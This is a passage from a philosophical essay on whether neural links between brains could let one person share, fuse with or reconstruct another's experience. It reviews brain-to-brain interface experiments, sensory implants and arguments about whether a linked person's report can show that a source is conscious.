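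Jerbi thought a positive result would strongly support the theory without proving it. That may be too generous, because seeing an image respond to your thoughts could feel extraordinary whatever the computer contributed to your consciousness. Jerbi acknowledged that a negative result would also be hard to interpret, since the equipment might have been too limited. The theory may not even predict a positive result. Tononi and Koch say that sensory pathways such as the retina don't contribute directly to consciousness, and this loop runs through the volunteer's eyes. They also suspect that a digital computer would count as many tiny systems rather than one, which would make it a poor candidate for becoming part of anyone's mind.

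### What Ben would get out of it

Ben wanted to know what red is like for Ana. If Koch is right, he can't find out while they are fused, because a single new subject with its own experience of red has replaced them both.

This red also might not resemble the one Ana saw before. In integrated information theory, an experience is identical to the whole cause–effect structure of the conscious system. Albantakis and colleagues say that changing the state of even one unit typically changes a large part of this structure. Fusion is a much bigger change, because it adds most of another brain to the system.

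Suppose the surgeons then disconnect the cable, and Ben is himself again. The fused subject's experience is over, so at best he remembers it. Sotala and Valpola warn that after separation neither person would have access to the other's knowledge, so anything Ben keeps has to reach his own brain while the link is working. This may be possible, because some mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and the sleeping half apparently has no memory of what happened until both halves have been awake together.

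Ben might have what Parfit calls *q-memory*. Someone q-remembers an experience if he seems to remember it, somebody (not necessarily him) had it, and his apparent memory depends on it in the way an ordinary memory would. Ben could q-remember the red that the fused subject saw. He might even q-remember a tomato that Ana ate last summer, if the fused subject recalled it and Ben's brain kept a record. That would be closer to what he wanted, and Russell did count memory as a kind of acquaintance. But remembering would be a new experience, which Ben's brain produces from stored traces. He would have to trust those traces to be faithful to Ana's red, just as he would have to trust a cable that gave him only a reconstruction.

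The best reply is that Ben survives the fusion as part of the new subject. Parfit thought fusion was neither clearly survival nor clearly death. It would change some of our traits and desires, but he remarked that "only the very self-satisfied" would call that dying. He compared choosing a fusion partner to choosing a spouse, and suggested a trial fusion first. Sotala and Valpola imagine Albert and Bob merging into "Albob", who remembers doing what each of them did and so may well feel like both. Some theories of personal identity imply that he *is* both. Others rule out surviving as someone who is also continuous with another person, so on those theories Albob may be a new person.

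Zohny and Savulescu think the speed of the merger matters, since a rapid one could break the connections between a person's earlier and later memories, intentions and character. The abrupt change that Koch predicts need not do this, because the few fibres that take the combined score past 40 would hardly affect what anyone remembers or wants. Ben might be psychologically almost the same just after the threshold as just before it, even if the theory implies that there is now a different subject. When Koch says that both people disappear, he means subjects of experience. Parfit's reasons for thinking that people might survive concern their psychology, so Koch and Parfit could both be right.

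If Ben does survive in this sense, he gains something a memory can't give him. He remembers how tomatoes used to look to him and now sees one with the help of Ana's visual cortex, so he might notice a difference. But Ana survives in the same sense, so the red is as much hers as his. He also learns about the red she used to see only if her visual cortex still produces the same colour now that it is connected to his. The fused subject could check this against Ana's memories of tomatoes, but it would recall them with a brain that was half Ben's.

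## When the receiving brain makes its own experience from the signals

Reconstruction, unlike sharing and fusion, doesn't depend on disputed theories of consciousness. It requires only a way to read activity in one brain and a way to change activity in another, and researchers have had both for more than a decade.

Suppose Ana and Ben use present-day equipment. Sensors record some of the activity in Ana's brain, and a computer decodes it by working out which of a few possible states she is in. The computer sends the result to a machine near Ben, which converts it into electrical or magnetic pulses and delivers them to part of his brain. His brain then responds much as it would to any other activity there. Ben experiences something only at this last step, after the computer has discarded almost all the information about what was going on in Ana's brain.

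### A word from India to France

*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014) describes how a person in Thiruvananthapuram, India, sent the word "hola" to a person in Strasbourg in March 2014. The sender imagined moving their hands for a 1 and their feet for a 0, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). A computer emailed each digit to Strasbourg. There, a robot held a magnetic coil against the back of the receiver's head, over the visual cortex. The coil delivered transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), brief magnetic pulses that pass through the skull and make neurons fire.

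For a 1, the pulse produced a *phosphene*, a flash of light that doesn't come from anything in front of the eyes. For a 0, the robot turned the coil 90 degrees at the same spot, and the receiver saw nothing. The receivers wore eye masks and earplugs. They described strong, clear flashes at the bottom of the visual field.

The four-letter word took 20 digits, which the sender transmitted seven times so that errors would cancel out. At two digits a minute, the transmission lasted more than an hour.

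Grau and colleagues call this "mind-to-mind" transmission, because both people were conscious of what they were doing. But the sender imagined moving a hand and the receiver saw a light. These experiences belong to different senses, so the receiver's experience can't have got its quality from the sender's.

Whether a pulse produces a flash of light or a feeling of touch depends on which part of the brain it stimulates. The brightness or firmness comes from the brain's response, not from the pulse itself. Neurons in the visual cortex normally fire because light has fallen on a particular part of the retina. When a magnetic coil makes them fire, the rest of the brain receives roughly the signals it would receive from a light in that position, and nothing in those signals indicates that a magnet caused them. Pressing on a closed eye works in a similar way. Neurons in the somatosensory cortex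 normally fire because something has touched a particular patch of skin, so an electrical current there feels like a touch on that patch.

### Rats, rockets and falling blocks

A year earlier, Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues had sent signals between the brains of paired rats (*A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*, 2013). An "encoder" rat pressed whichever of two levers had a light above it, while electrodes recorded nerve impulses in its motor cortex. A computer compared the number of impulses with an average from earlier trials and converted the difference into a number of pulses, which it delivered to the motor cortex of a "decoder" rat in another box. A long train of pulses meant the right-hand lever. In a second task, the encoder felt with its whiskers whether a gap was narrow or wide, and the pulses went to the decoder's touch cortex.

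The decoders did better than chance, and fell to chance when the researchers disconnected the cable. But the decoders had already learned, with no other rat involved, that many pulses meant one choice and few or none meant the other. A rat could learn to use a buzzer in the same way. Neurons in the decoder's touch cortex responded both to the pulses and to touches on its own whiskers, so the decoder may have felt something there, but this doesn't show that it felt a narrow gap.

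In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) had people defend a city in a computer game. The sender could see enemy rockets but had no controls, so he signaled to fire by imagining moving his right hand. A mile away, the receiver sat facing a blank wall, listening to music or an audiobook, with a coil over his motor cortex. A pulse from the coil made his hand jerk up and drop onto a touchpad, which fired the cannon.

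The sender's intention made the receiver's hand twitch. Rao and colleagues measured the receivers' hand movements but not what the receivers felt. Each man presumably felt his hand move, but he would have felt much the same if somebody had pulled it with a string. The experiment therefore seems to provide no evidence that the receivers experienced the sender's intention.

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) connected three people at a time. Two senders watched a game like *Tetris* and decided whether to rotate a falling block. The receiver, who couldn't see the gap the block had to fill, got a flash for "yes" or none for "no" from each sender in turn and then chose. The senders saw the choice and sent a second round of advice. The software made one sender unreliable by reversing the message on ten of the sixteen trials, and the receivers gradually learned to trust the other sender.

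That last result is evidence against the idea that the receivers knew the senders' decisions directly. They knew only the flashes directly, and they weighed them as you might weigh two friends' advice, by finding out whose had been right.

| Link | Taken from | Delivered to | Who took part | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pais-Vieira and colleagues, levers | Motor cortex | Motor cortex | 3 encoder and 4 decoder rats | 64% (chance 50%) |
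| Pais-Vieira and colleagues, whiskers | Touch cortex | Touch cortex | 2 encoder and 5 decoder rats | 62% (chance 50%) |
| Rao and colleagues | Scalp, imagined hand movement | Motor cortex | 3 pairs of men | 83%, 25% and 38% of rockets hit; none with the coil reversed |
| Grau and colleagues | Scalp, imagined hand or foot movement | Visual cortex | 1 sender, 3 receivers | 89% and 96% of digits correct in the two final transmissions |
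| Jiang and colleagues | Scalp, response to a flickering light | Visual cortex | 5 groups of three | 81% of trials correct |

### What a guinea pig heard

All these links sent yes-or-no answers. A richer link connected guinea pigs to people. In *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* (2021), Richter, La Faire and colleagues played spoken words to guinea pigs and recorded the responses of midbrain neurons tuned to different pitches. They converted the timing of those responses into electrical pulses and delivered them through people's cochlear implants, which stimulate the inner ear. The translation layer passed on this pattern without identifying the word, so the listeners had to interpret it themselves.

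The first two listeners didn't know that the sounds were words, but noticed differences in length, rhythm and loudness. After the researchers told them, they started hearing words, though often the wrong ones. One listener heard "ditch" as "Willhelm", and heard "Willhelm" again when the researchers replayed "ditch" without saying so.

Eight others, with no training, picked the right word from four 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They picked the same word both times, right or wrong, on 54% of the items. That suggests they were hearing something definite, although a person might also repeat a choice because they preferred one of the printed words.

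The listener's brain made the name "Willhelm" out of a pattern of pulses and a lifetime of hearing people talk. This is an unusually clear case of reconstruction, because the guinea pig couldn't have supplied what the listener experienced.

### Links since 2025

Human brain-to-brain links have changed little since BrainNet. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, still lists the experiments by Grau and Jiang as the milestones for people. More recent work mostly replaces one of the two human brains with something else. In *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* (2025), a person wearing an EEG cap steers two mice at once, using eight commands such as "both left". A choice among eight commands carries three bits, but the mice receive only a push to the left or right and none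 of the person's thoughts.

*Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch* (2025) describes a link between a paralysed person's brain and another person's hand. When the paralysed person, who had electrodes implanted in the brain, intended to grasp something, a computer stimulated an able-bodied partner's muscles to close the partner's hand. The implant also stimulated the paralysed person's touch cortex to indicate how soft the object was. While blindfolded, the paralysed person could tell objects of different softness apart with 64% accuracy. Working with a second partner, who had impaired arms, the paralysed person helped pour from a bottle successfully 94% of the time.

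The title describes "shared" touch, and the two people may well have been feeling the same object, one through the skin of the hand and the other through electrodes. That doesn't mean they shared a sensation, just as Ana and Ben don't share a sensation of wool when they each hold one end of a scarf.

### What implants can make people see and feel

Implants for blind and paralysed people are the best guide to the receiving half of a link. Their signals come from a camera or a robotic hand, so researchers can concentrate on producing a good experience in the person.

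*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025) reports a trial of PRIMA, a chip for people who have lost the light-sensing cells in the centre of the retina. Glasses with a camera project near-infrared images onto the chip, which according to Physics World is a square two millimetres across with 378 pixels. The trial enrolled 38 people. Retinal Physician reports that after a year 81% had a clinically meaningful improvement, with an average gain of about 25 letters, and that 84% used the device for reading at home. Half of the participants had complications from the surgery. Average sight at the end was still only about 20/400, which means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 400 feet.

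PRIMA stands in for the first cells in the visual pathway and leaves the later ones to work as usual. That probably helps, since the translation layer has less to get right. Users of two earlier retinal implants, Argus II and IRIS II, had a harder time. At least at first, they had to learn to interpret what they saw. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* quotes their descriptions of "flickering lights" and "Eiffel Tower lights", and says that they had to build up a personal "lexicon of flashes" using touch, hearing and memory.

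Stimulating the visual cortex also produces mostly spots of light, called phosphenes. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. Eighty-eight of them produced phosphenes, and electrodes less than half a millimetre apart produced separate ones. After training, she could recognise letters such as I, L and C. The two blind people in *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* had 400 and 512 electrodes. The stimulation twice set off a seizure, so researchers can't simply raise the current to produce a fuller picture.

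Artificial touch has become more varied. The University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Fine-Tuned Brain-Computer Interface Makes Prosthetic Limbs Feel More Real* lists a January 2025 *Science* paper by Giacomo Valle and colleagues, who evoked the feeling of edges and motion by stimulating the touch cortex in patterns. Neuroscience News' *BCI Helps Paralyzed Users Feel Again* describes an experiment in which Ceci Verbaarschot and colleagues let three paralysed men control their own stimulation. The men adjusted it to create sensations that suited particular objects, without knowing which settings they were changing.

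This method is sensible because only the person can say whether a setting feels right. In a neural link, though, it would have the same problem as Dennett's plug, because Ben could tune the translation layer until he saw a convincing tomato, regardless of how the tomato looked to Ana.

Stimulation may also alter the brain that receives it. *The unexpected sight* describes a man who had been completely blind for more than three years. After researchers began stimulating his visual cortex, some of his natural sight came back, and he could read large print. Nature Asia (2026) reports that a man with complete tetraplegia gained some feeling in his wrist, which lasted more than two months after stimulation stopped. These are single cases and don't establish that stimulation caused the changes. If such changes are common, though, Ben might be judging Ana's red with a brain that the link has changed.

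### Source, landing point or learned use

Grau's flashes suggest that the landing point fixes what an experience is like. Some other experiments suggest that it isn't so simple.

In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur described ferrets in which surgeons had redirected fibres from the retina into the auditory pathway on one side of the brain soon after birth. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound, with the light reaching only the normal side of the brain. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the light spout. So the ferrets treated signals in their auditory cortex as visual.

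The only evidence is the ferrets' choice of spout, which doesn't show that they *saw* the light. Their auditory cortex had also developed a map of the visual field, and its neurons had come to respond much like those in the visual cortex. You could say that the quality of the experience followed the source of the signals, or that the area receiving them had become a visual area, but in an animal rewired at birth these mean nearly the same thing.

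In 2006, Ron Kupers and colleagues reported that they had trained blind and sighted people to recognise patterns through a grid of electrodes on the tongue, then applied TMS to their visual cortex. Some participants who had been blind from early in life reported feeling a sensation on the tongue, but the sighted participants did not. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that activity in the visual cortex must always feel visual. It is also hard to explain by learning alone, because the same training had no such effect on the sighted participants.

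The best explanation is probably that the kind of experience depends on the history of the brain area that receives the signals, especially its early history. The 57-year-old woman had lost her sight as an adult, and sixteen years later electrodes in her visual cortex still made her see flashes of light. Ben is a sighted adult, so he should see colours if the cable ends in his colour area and feel something on his skin if it ends in his touch cortex.

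Learning can still change what the receiver does with the signal. In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita built a chair with 400 small vibrating points in its back, which reproduced the image from a television camera as a pattern on the sitter's skin. Blind people began to perceive objects as in front of them after practice, if they moved the camera themselves. They could still feel the vibrations on their backs when they paid attention to them. The perceived location had changed, but it is doubtful whether the feeling had become visual in any other way.

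A signal can be useful almost wherever it is delivered. *A Brain to Spine Interface for Transferring Artificial Sensory Information* describes rats that received another rat's whisker signals as pulses to the spinal cord, which doesn't normally carry touch from the whiskers. At first, a single pulse meant a wide gap and a train of 101 meant a narrow one, and trained rats could use these signals. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a patient, Sarah, who feels warmth in her right palm whenever her partner pictures holding her hand. She may find the warmth moving, and it may be perfectly reliable, but it gives her no direct experience of what her partner is picturing, because the couple could have chosen a different sensation, such as cold in her left foot, to signal the same thing.

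This dependence on Ben's own brain makes it hard to solve Locke's puzzle with a neural link. Suppose Ana's experience of red is like Ben's experience of green. A link that turns her brain's response to ripe tomatoes into his brain's response to them will make him see red as he always has, so the difference will stay hidden.

### What a link would need before sharing or fusion became plausible

Reconstruction can explain all the experiments so far. In several of them, Ben's counterpart reconstructed only the sender's answer, not the sender's experience. A link would have to improve in at least four physical respects before the other accounts became serious alternatives.

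The most obvious limit is bandwidth. Rao's decoder tracked the strength of one rhythm at one electrode on the scalp and ignored all other activity in the sender's brain. At the other end, 512 electrodes amount to about one for every 400,000 of the 200 million fibres in the corpus callosum.

Boxuan Jiang argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that adding electrodes won't help in proportion. Jiang cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that people typing, moving or remembering make choices at only about 10 bits a second. That is 300 times the rate at which "hola" reached Strasbourg, but tiny compared with the brain's raw activity. So an interface might record vastly more and still not let anyone say or do much more. This matters less for Ana and Ben than for people who want to type faster, because Ben wants to experience what Ana sees, and she may see far more in a second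 than she can act on. Jiang allows that a faster stream of content might exist inside the brain but leaves its size open.

Bandwidth is not enough if the two brains use different codes. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex to another's. To be useful immediately, the pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. Vision raises the same difficulty, because no neuron in Ben's brain is labelled as the counterpart of the one that responds to crimson in Ana's. *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another* (2024) is an attempt to compute such correspondences. Alternatively, Ben's brain could learn Ana's code, as Hirstein expects it to during the tuning period.

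Improving only bandwidth and matching, however, would just give Ben a better copy, in the way that a perfect recording of a concert is still a recording. For Ana and Ben to have a single experience, activity in the two brains would have to belong to a single process, and the delay between them affects whether it can.

Brain areas that bind by oscillating together at 40 cycles a second complete each cycle in 25 milliseconds. Signals between Pais-Vieira's rats took about 20 milliseconds within one laboratory, which is most of a cycle. When the researchers put the encoder in Brazil and the decoder in North Carolina, the delay averaged 232 milliseconds and varied widely. A steady delay might not matter much, since two areas can stay in step with a constant lag, but an erratic delay would make staying in step very hard. Yet the decoders were correct 62% of the time over either distance. Evidently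 they didn't need to be in step with the encoders, and could use the signals despite the delay.

The signals would probably also have to run both ways, which existing links barely do. When a decoder rat chose correctly, the encoder got an extra drink of water, and BrainNet's senders saw the receiver's move on a screen. Neither kind of feedback puts one brain's activity directly into the other. According to integrated information theory, a one-way cable can't fuse two brains, however thick it is, because the receiver can't affect the source. Sharing an experience may also require two-way signals, if Ben's frontal lobes have to resonate with Ana's perceptual areas.

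Even a link with all four features might give Ben only what Cochrane calls a replica. But it would then be debatable where one process stopped and the other started, whereas with an email and a magnet that point is obvious.

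## What the linked person's report can prove

Nobody doubts that Ana has experiences, which has made her a convenient source. Suppose instead that a curtain hides what is at the other end of Ben's cable. It could be a person, a bat or a machine, and the researchers hope Ben can tell them whether it experiences anything. He shuts his eyes and says, "I see red."

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recommended roughly this experiment in 2015 on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. He suggests finding out whether a robot is conscious by wiring a human brain to it and seeing what the person feels. He also considers a toaster. If a friend hit it with a sledgehammer while you were connected, would you feel only that it was breaking, or something painful as well?

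A reader whom Goertzel addresses as Aaron pointed out that whatever you felt through a neural link might be your own brain's reconstruction. If an engineer ran a wire from a toaster's heating element to a part of your brain where stimulation causes pain, you would feel pain when you made toast, but you would learn nothing about whether the toaster suffers.

### The signal argument

Put more carefully, the argument has three premises:

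1. Ben's brain causes Ben's words.
2. The source affects Ben's brain only through the signals that cross the link.
3. A source without experience could send the same signals.

It follows that Ben could say "I see red", with complete sincerity, whether or not the source has ever experienced anything.

The strength of his report as evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability that he would say it if the source has experiences, divided by the probability that he would say it if the source has none. The rule for using it is:

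odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose you gave the source a 0.3 probability of being conscious before Ben spoke. If Ben is equally likely to say "I see red" whether or not the source is conscious, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.3.

The ratio is exactly 1 only if unconscious sources are *as likely* as conscious ones to send these signals. The last premise is only that they could send them. A forger could produce a perfect banknote, but most perfect-looking banknotes are genuine. If unconscious sources are less likely to send these signals, Ben's report is some evidence that the source is conscious.

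But then the signals would be evidence too, and an engineer could read them off a screen without feeling anything. Given a complete record of what crossed the cable, Ben's report adds no evidence about the source. This follows from the first two premises alone, so it holds even if no unconscious source could send the signals. Ben's brain might still be a useful instrument, since it might pick out a pattern the engineer would miss.

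Goertzel considers the objection that we have only the receiver's word for what he felt, and answers that another scientist could be wired to the receiver to check. That might reassure us about Ben, the receiver, but the other scientist gets her signals from Ben's brain, so her knowledge of the source he is linked to is even less direct than his. If each observer's report has a likelihood ratio of 1, a hundred reports still leave the probability at 0.3.

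Ben may be better placed than the people listening to him. If sharing is possible and Ana is behind the curtain, he has her very experience. Some philosophers would say this gives him better grounds for his belief than he would have if the source were an unconscious machine, just as a person who sees a tomato has better grounds for believing in it than a person who hallucinates one. But Ben would be just as confident whether the source was Ana or the machine, so his confidence can't help anyone decide which it is.

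### Whether an unconscious source could send the signals

Visual implants already show that a device can make a person see something without having any experience itself. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that surgeons have put 34 wireless stimulators with 544 electrodes into the visual cortex of a blind patient, the third to receive the system. Its developers compare the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander. *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision* reports that blind participants could recognise up to 86 shapes a minute when researchers traced letters on the surface of the visual cortex by stimulating electrodes in sequence.

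These signals are crude, though. Perhaps only a conscious brain could send the millions of coordinated signals that would make Ben experience a whole kitchen with a tomato in it.

This suggestion fails for a one-way link, because the signals could come from a recorder. Sotala's *Book review* describes a scenario in which people record conscious states and replay them as entertainment. If the researchers connect Ben to a recorder that replays the signals Ana's brain sent yesterday, and his brain is in the same condition as it was then, he will say what he said yesterday, however rich the signals are. The recording is good evidence that somebody like Ana was once there to record, just as a photograph of a tomato is evidence of a tomato, but it doesn't show that Ben is connected to anyone now.

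A recording can't stand in for Ana's brain if signals run both ways, because the source then has to respond to Ben. An unconscious stand-in would have to react as her brain does, and whether one is possible depends on what consciousness is.

According to integrated information theory, a network with no experience could behave just like a conscious one. A *feed-forward* network, in which signals never loop back, has a φ of zero and therefore no experience. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes how to make one that imitates a conscious network. In the conscious network, loops let a unit's earlier states affect it again. The imitation replaces the loops with chains of extra units that pass each earlier state forward one step at a time, so later units get the same information about the past. In the worked example, the two networks behave identically over at least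 four time steps, for 9⁴ (6,561) input states.

Nobody is likely to build such a copy of Ana. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that imitating a human brain in this way for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical" resources. These copies also tend to stop behaving like the original when someone intervenes in them, and a two-way cable is an intervention unless the builder has planned for Ben's signals as inputs. But supporters of the theory don't need such an elaborate copy. Albantakis and colleagues think an ordinary digital computer could in principle emulate any function that conscious humans perform while experiencing nothing, or nothing much like what we experience.

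Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, use the same imitation networks to argue against integrated information theory and other theories that identify consciousness with a causal structure, such as feedback loops. They conclude that such theories are either false or outside science. Other theories explain consciousness by what a system does with information, for example making it available in a global workspace. On that view, a machine that could replace Ana's brain through a long two-way exchange might well need a workspace of its own and would then be conscious, so the likelihood ratio would be well above 1.

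A workspace theorist and a supporter of integrated information theory could hear Ben say the same words and draw different conclusions because they start from different theories. *When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that they disagree partly about how finely to describe a system's functions, since two networks with the same outputs can work differently inside. A cable that carries only the outputs can't show which description matters for experience.

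It is also hard to keep the signal argument from applying to Ana herself. Her own brain causes her words, so if an unconscious brain could have produced them too, her saying "I see red" is no evidence that she is conscious. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) make a version of this argument against integrated information theory in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. If experience has no connection with anything measurable, they argue, we can't trust even people's reports of their own experiences, which the theory takes as its starting point.

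Hardly anyone is that sceptical in practice. We believe Ana because she is built like us, and it would be odd if similar brains produced similar words but only one of them had experiences. This argument from similarity doesn't need a neural link, so the question is whether a link can add anything to it. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, who has designed a link between a human brain and a machine, thinks he can answer the signal argument.

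### McGinn's transplant

In *How to Solve the Problem of Other Minds*, McGinn proposes "brain splicing", in which surgeons replace his visual cortex with yours. If you are a zombie, a being that seems like a person but lacks experience, he will have no visual experience after the operation. If you are conscious, he will see again, and you won't. He could also settle Locke's question of whether a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. If things that used to look red to him now look green, your colours were the reverse of his.

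Horgan published the same text in *A Modest Proposal for Solving the Solipsism Problem*, with an introduction complaining that scientists have no "consciousness meter". McGinn in effect proposes to use himself as the meter. He would do the same with bats, reptiles and insects, and with trees if the equipment were advanced enough.

Hooking one brain up to another, which McGinn writes is all he needs, isn't the same as transplanting part of a brain. In the transplant, McGinn's own visual cortex has been removed, so it can't be producing the red he sees. With the cable, Ben's own visual cortex is still in his head and may be producing all the red he sees. But the cable can leave the source brain whole and working normally, while a transplant tests part of a brain cut off from everything it used to work with.

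The signal argument applies even to the transplant. The parts of McGinn's brain that produce his words are still his own, and your visual cortex affects them only by sending them signals. If your cortex is zombie tissue that works just like ordinary tissue, it sends the same signals, so McGinn will say that he can see and will pass an eye test. He would report blindness only if the tissue failed to do its job, and the surgeons could have discovered that failure without operating, by giving you an eye test.

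The same goes for the silicon replacement he mentions. He thinks a silicon visual cortex might duplicate the functions of the old tissue without producing experiences, and that experimenters could try different materials to see which ones do produce them. But the linked person would give an equally positive report for every material that duplicated the functions.

McGinn's test for reversed colours has a further problem, which Dennett illustrates with a prank. You wake up after secret brain surgery and the grass looks red. The surgeon may have switched the signals early in your visual system, which would change your experience. Or she may have altered only your access to memories of how grass used to look, so that the same experience now seems wrong. You couldn't work out which she did from anything you noticed. McGinn's test requires surgeons to join your visual cortex to his memories, so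 if the grass startles him, the join may be the cause.

McGinn discusses a different objection, that your tissue may have been unconscious in your head and become conscious only in his. He concedes that he can't strictly rule this out, but finds it far more plausible that the tissue has the same causal powers in both places. He sees no reason why his head could "inject consciousness" into it if yours, which is just like his, could not. He proposes a law that, other things being equal, a brain part that is conscious in one subject will be conscious in any other.

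Suppose this persuades you that McGinn has a 90% chance of seeing after the operation if the donor was conscious and a 10% chance if the donor wasn't, and that we can trust his report. If he says he sees, the odds that the donor was conscious rise ninefold, from 0.43 to about 3.86, and the probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.79.

I doubt the reply justifies the nine in the cases where we would need it. If the donor's head is just like McGinn's, that similarity is already a strong reason to think the donor is conscious, so nobody should have started at 0.3. Using the similarity again to interpret the result counts it twice. We might reasonably start at 0.3 with an insect or a chip, but their "heads" aren't just like McGinn's, and his may well supply something theirs lack.

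This could happen even with a human donor. Someone in a dreamless coma might have a healthy visual cortex but a brainstem that no longer keeps the rest of the brain awake. That cortex might work perfectly in McGinn's head. If a headlight shines when you fit it to your car, that doesn't show it was shining in the car it came from, which may have had a flat battery. McGinn can rightly say that other things aren't equal in the coma case. But we don't know whether they are equal with an insect, and that is much of what we wanted to find out.

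His law fits Hirstein's view much better than it fits higher-order theories, under which the new head would supply part of what makes the tissue's activity conscious. The reply is even weaker if Ben has only a cable, because his own visual cortex could be responsible for what he sees.

In 1999, in a passage Hirstein quotes, McGinn saw no way to extend introspection beyond its present limits. He now calls other minds the only philosophical problem he can think of that an experiment could in principle resolve. The two positions may be compatible, because after the operation he would be introspecting in the ordinary way, on tissue that has become his. But he would then know directly only that he himself is seeing. He writes that your being conscious would no longer be a matter of inference, yet he needs the law to get from his experience to yours, and he defends the law by calling it plausible.

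### A second mind or a bigger one

Fusion may not prove that the other brain was conscious either, even though the merged subject would have the source's memories as well as Ben's and could apparently remember being conscious as the source. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who writes the blog Qualia Computing, describes an objection that he credits to the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik. The other brain may have been entirely unconscious and only given Ben a *hardware upgrade*. His expanded mind would then experience records of what the other brain did as memories, and its impression of having joined another mind could be, as Gómez Emilsson puts it, a fantasy.

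McGinn's appeal to causal powers is little help here. He could say that if the other brain supports experience now, it must have done so before the link, but an upgrade can expand what Ben experiences without having any experience of its own, as a hearing aid can.

Gómez Emilsson's solution is to make the other brain do something by itself. He calls the task a *phenomenal puzzle*, meaning a problem that only a conscious being could solve, because solving it requires comparing experiences. His example is to arrange colours on a map so that the distance between any two matches how different they look. The protocol in Qualia Computing's *Beyond Turing* goes like this, with Ben as the tester:

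1. Ben reads the puzzle but has no time to solve it.
2. Ben and the source merge, and the merged subject goes over the puzzle. It can attend to a patch of yellow and decide to call *that* yellow, so both halves will mean the same thing by the word.
3. They separate. Doctors sedate Ben so that he can't work on the puzzle.
4. The source works on it alone, possibly with a computer but without the internet.
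5. When the source claims to have an answer, they merge again, and the merged subject goes over the solution.
6. They separate once more. If Ben can now give the answer, the source must have been conscious.

This deals with the hardware upgrade fairly well, because Ben was unconscious while somebody or something solved the puzzle, so his enlarged mind didn't solve it. The merged subject might still have solved it quickly during the second merger, so Gómez Emilsson would choose puzzles that took earlier merged subjects longer. Ben also has to remember the answer after the separation, which may not be possible.

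If all this goes well, the protocol shows that the source can solve the puzzle. Concluding that the source is conscious also requires assuming that nothing unconscious could solve it, and the colour map gives little support to that assumption because arithmetic can produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that red and orange are 10 just noticeable steps apart, orange and yellow are also 10 apart, and red and yellow are 14 apart. Since 10² + 10² is 200 and 14² is 196, the three colours belong at the corners of a triangle with very nearly a right angle at orange. More colours require longer calculations of the same kind. Gómez Emilsson himself compares the answer to CIELAB, a standard colour map that researchers built from measurements of human vision and that any computer can use.

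He would reply that the source has no internet and has to find the differences by examining its own experience. But it only has to register the differences. A system that responds differently to crimson and vermilion can measure how much one has to change before its response changes, and this leaves open whether the system experiences anything. The source may also have learned how Ben's brain tells colours apart while the two were merged. Dennett's wine-tasting machine grades a Pinot in a similar way.

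A cleverer puzzle might be harder to solve without being conscious, though Herzog and Doerig argue in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons* that an unconscious system could carry out the functions that one recent theory ties to consciousness, such as checking whether a perception is real and deciding when to stop deliberating. Gómez Emilsson suggests having psychologists and previous participants certify which puzzles require experience. They could confirm that people solve a puzzle by attending to their experiences. But to confirm that nothing unconscious can solve it, they would need to try it on some systems they already knew to be unconscious, including very capable ones, and if they could identify those, they wouldn't need the test.

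*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that behavioural tests can mistake behaviour for consciousness, and this is a behavioural test even though it involves surgery. It may still be a better test than conversation. Suppose a conscious source had a 60% chance of solving the puzzle and an unconscious one had a 20% chance. A solution would then raise the probability that the source is conscious from 0.3 to about 0.56. Gómez Emilsson claims that there would be no false positives, which amounts to replacing the 20% with zero. On integrated information theory, a suitably programmed computer might do as well as any conscious source without being conscious, in which case a solution would leave the probability at 0.3.

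### When Ben feels nothing

If Ben is linked for an hour and reports nothing, it would be rash to conclude that the brain or machine at the other end has no experiences.

A linked person might feel nothing simply because the cable ends in the wrong place, since even conscious people often feel nothing when electrodes stimulate their own brains. In the experiments reported in *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, people almost always noticed stimulation of their early visual areas, but rarely noticed it in later ones, such as an area that responds to faces. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Shi and colleagues (2020) collected reports from 67 people after stimulating 1,537 places in the cortex. According to *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, an account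 of that study by one of its researchers, stimulating high-level networks such as the default network rarely affected what people experienced.

More current may not help. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, notes that when people do notice stimulation of a higher visual area, it takes about as much current as in an early one. The review suggests that higher areas may generally need more complicated patterns of activity than a single electrode can produce. This is a problem for Hirstein's operation, which relies on those areas. A few crude fibres might have no effect, and the surgeons could not tell whether the fibres or the theory was at fault.

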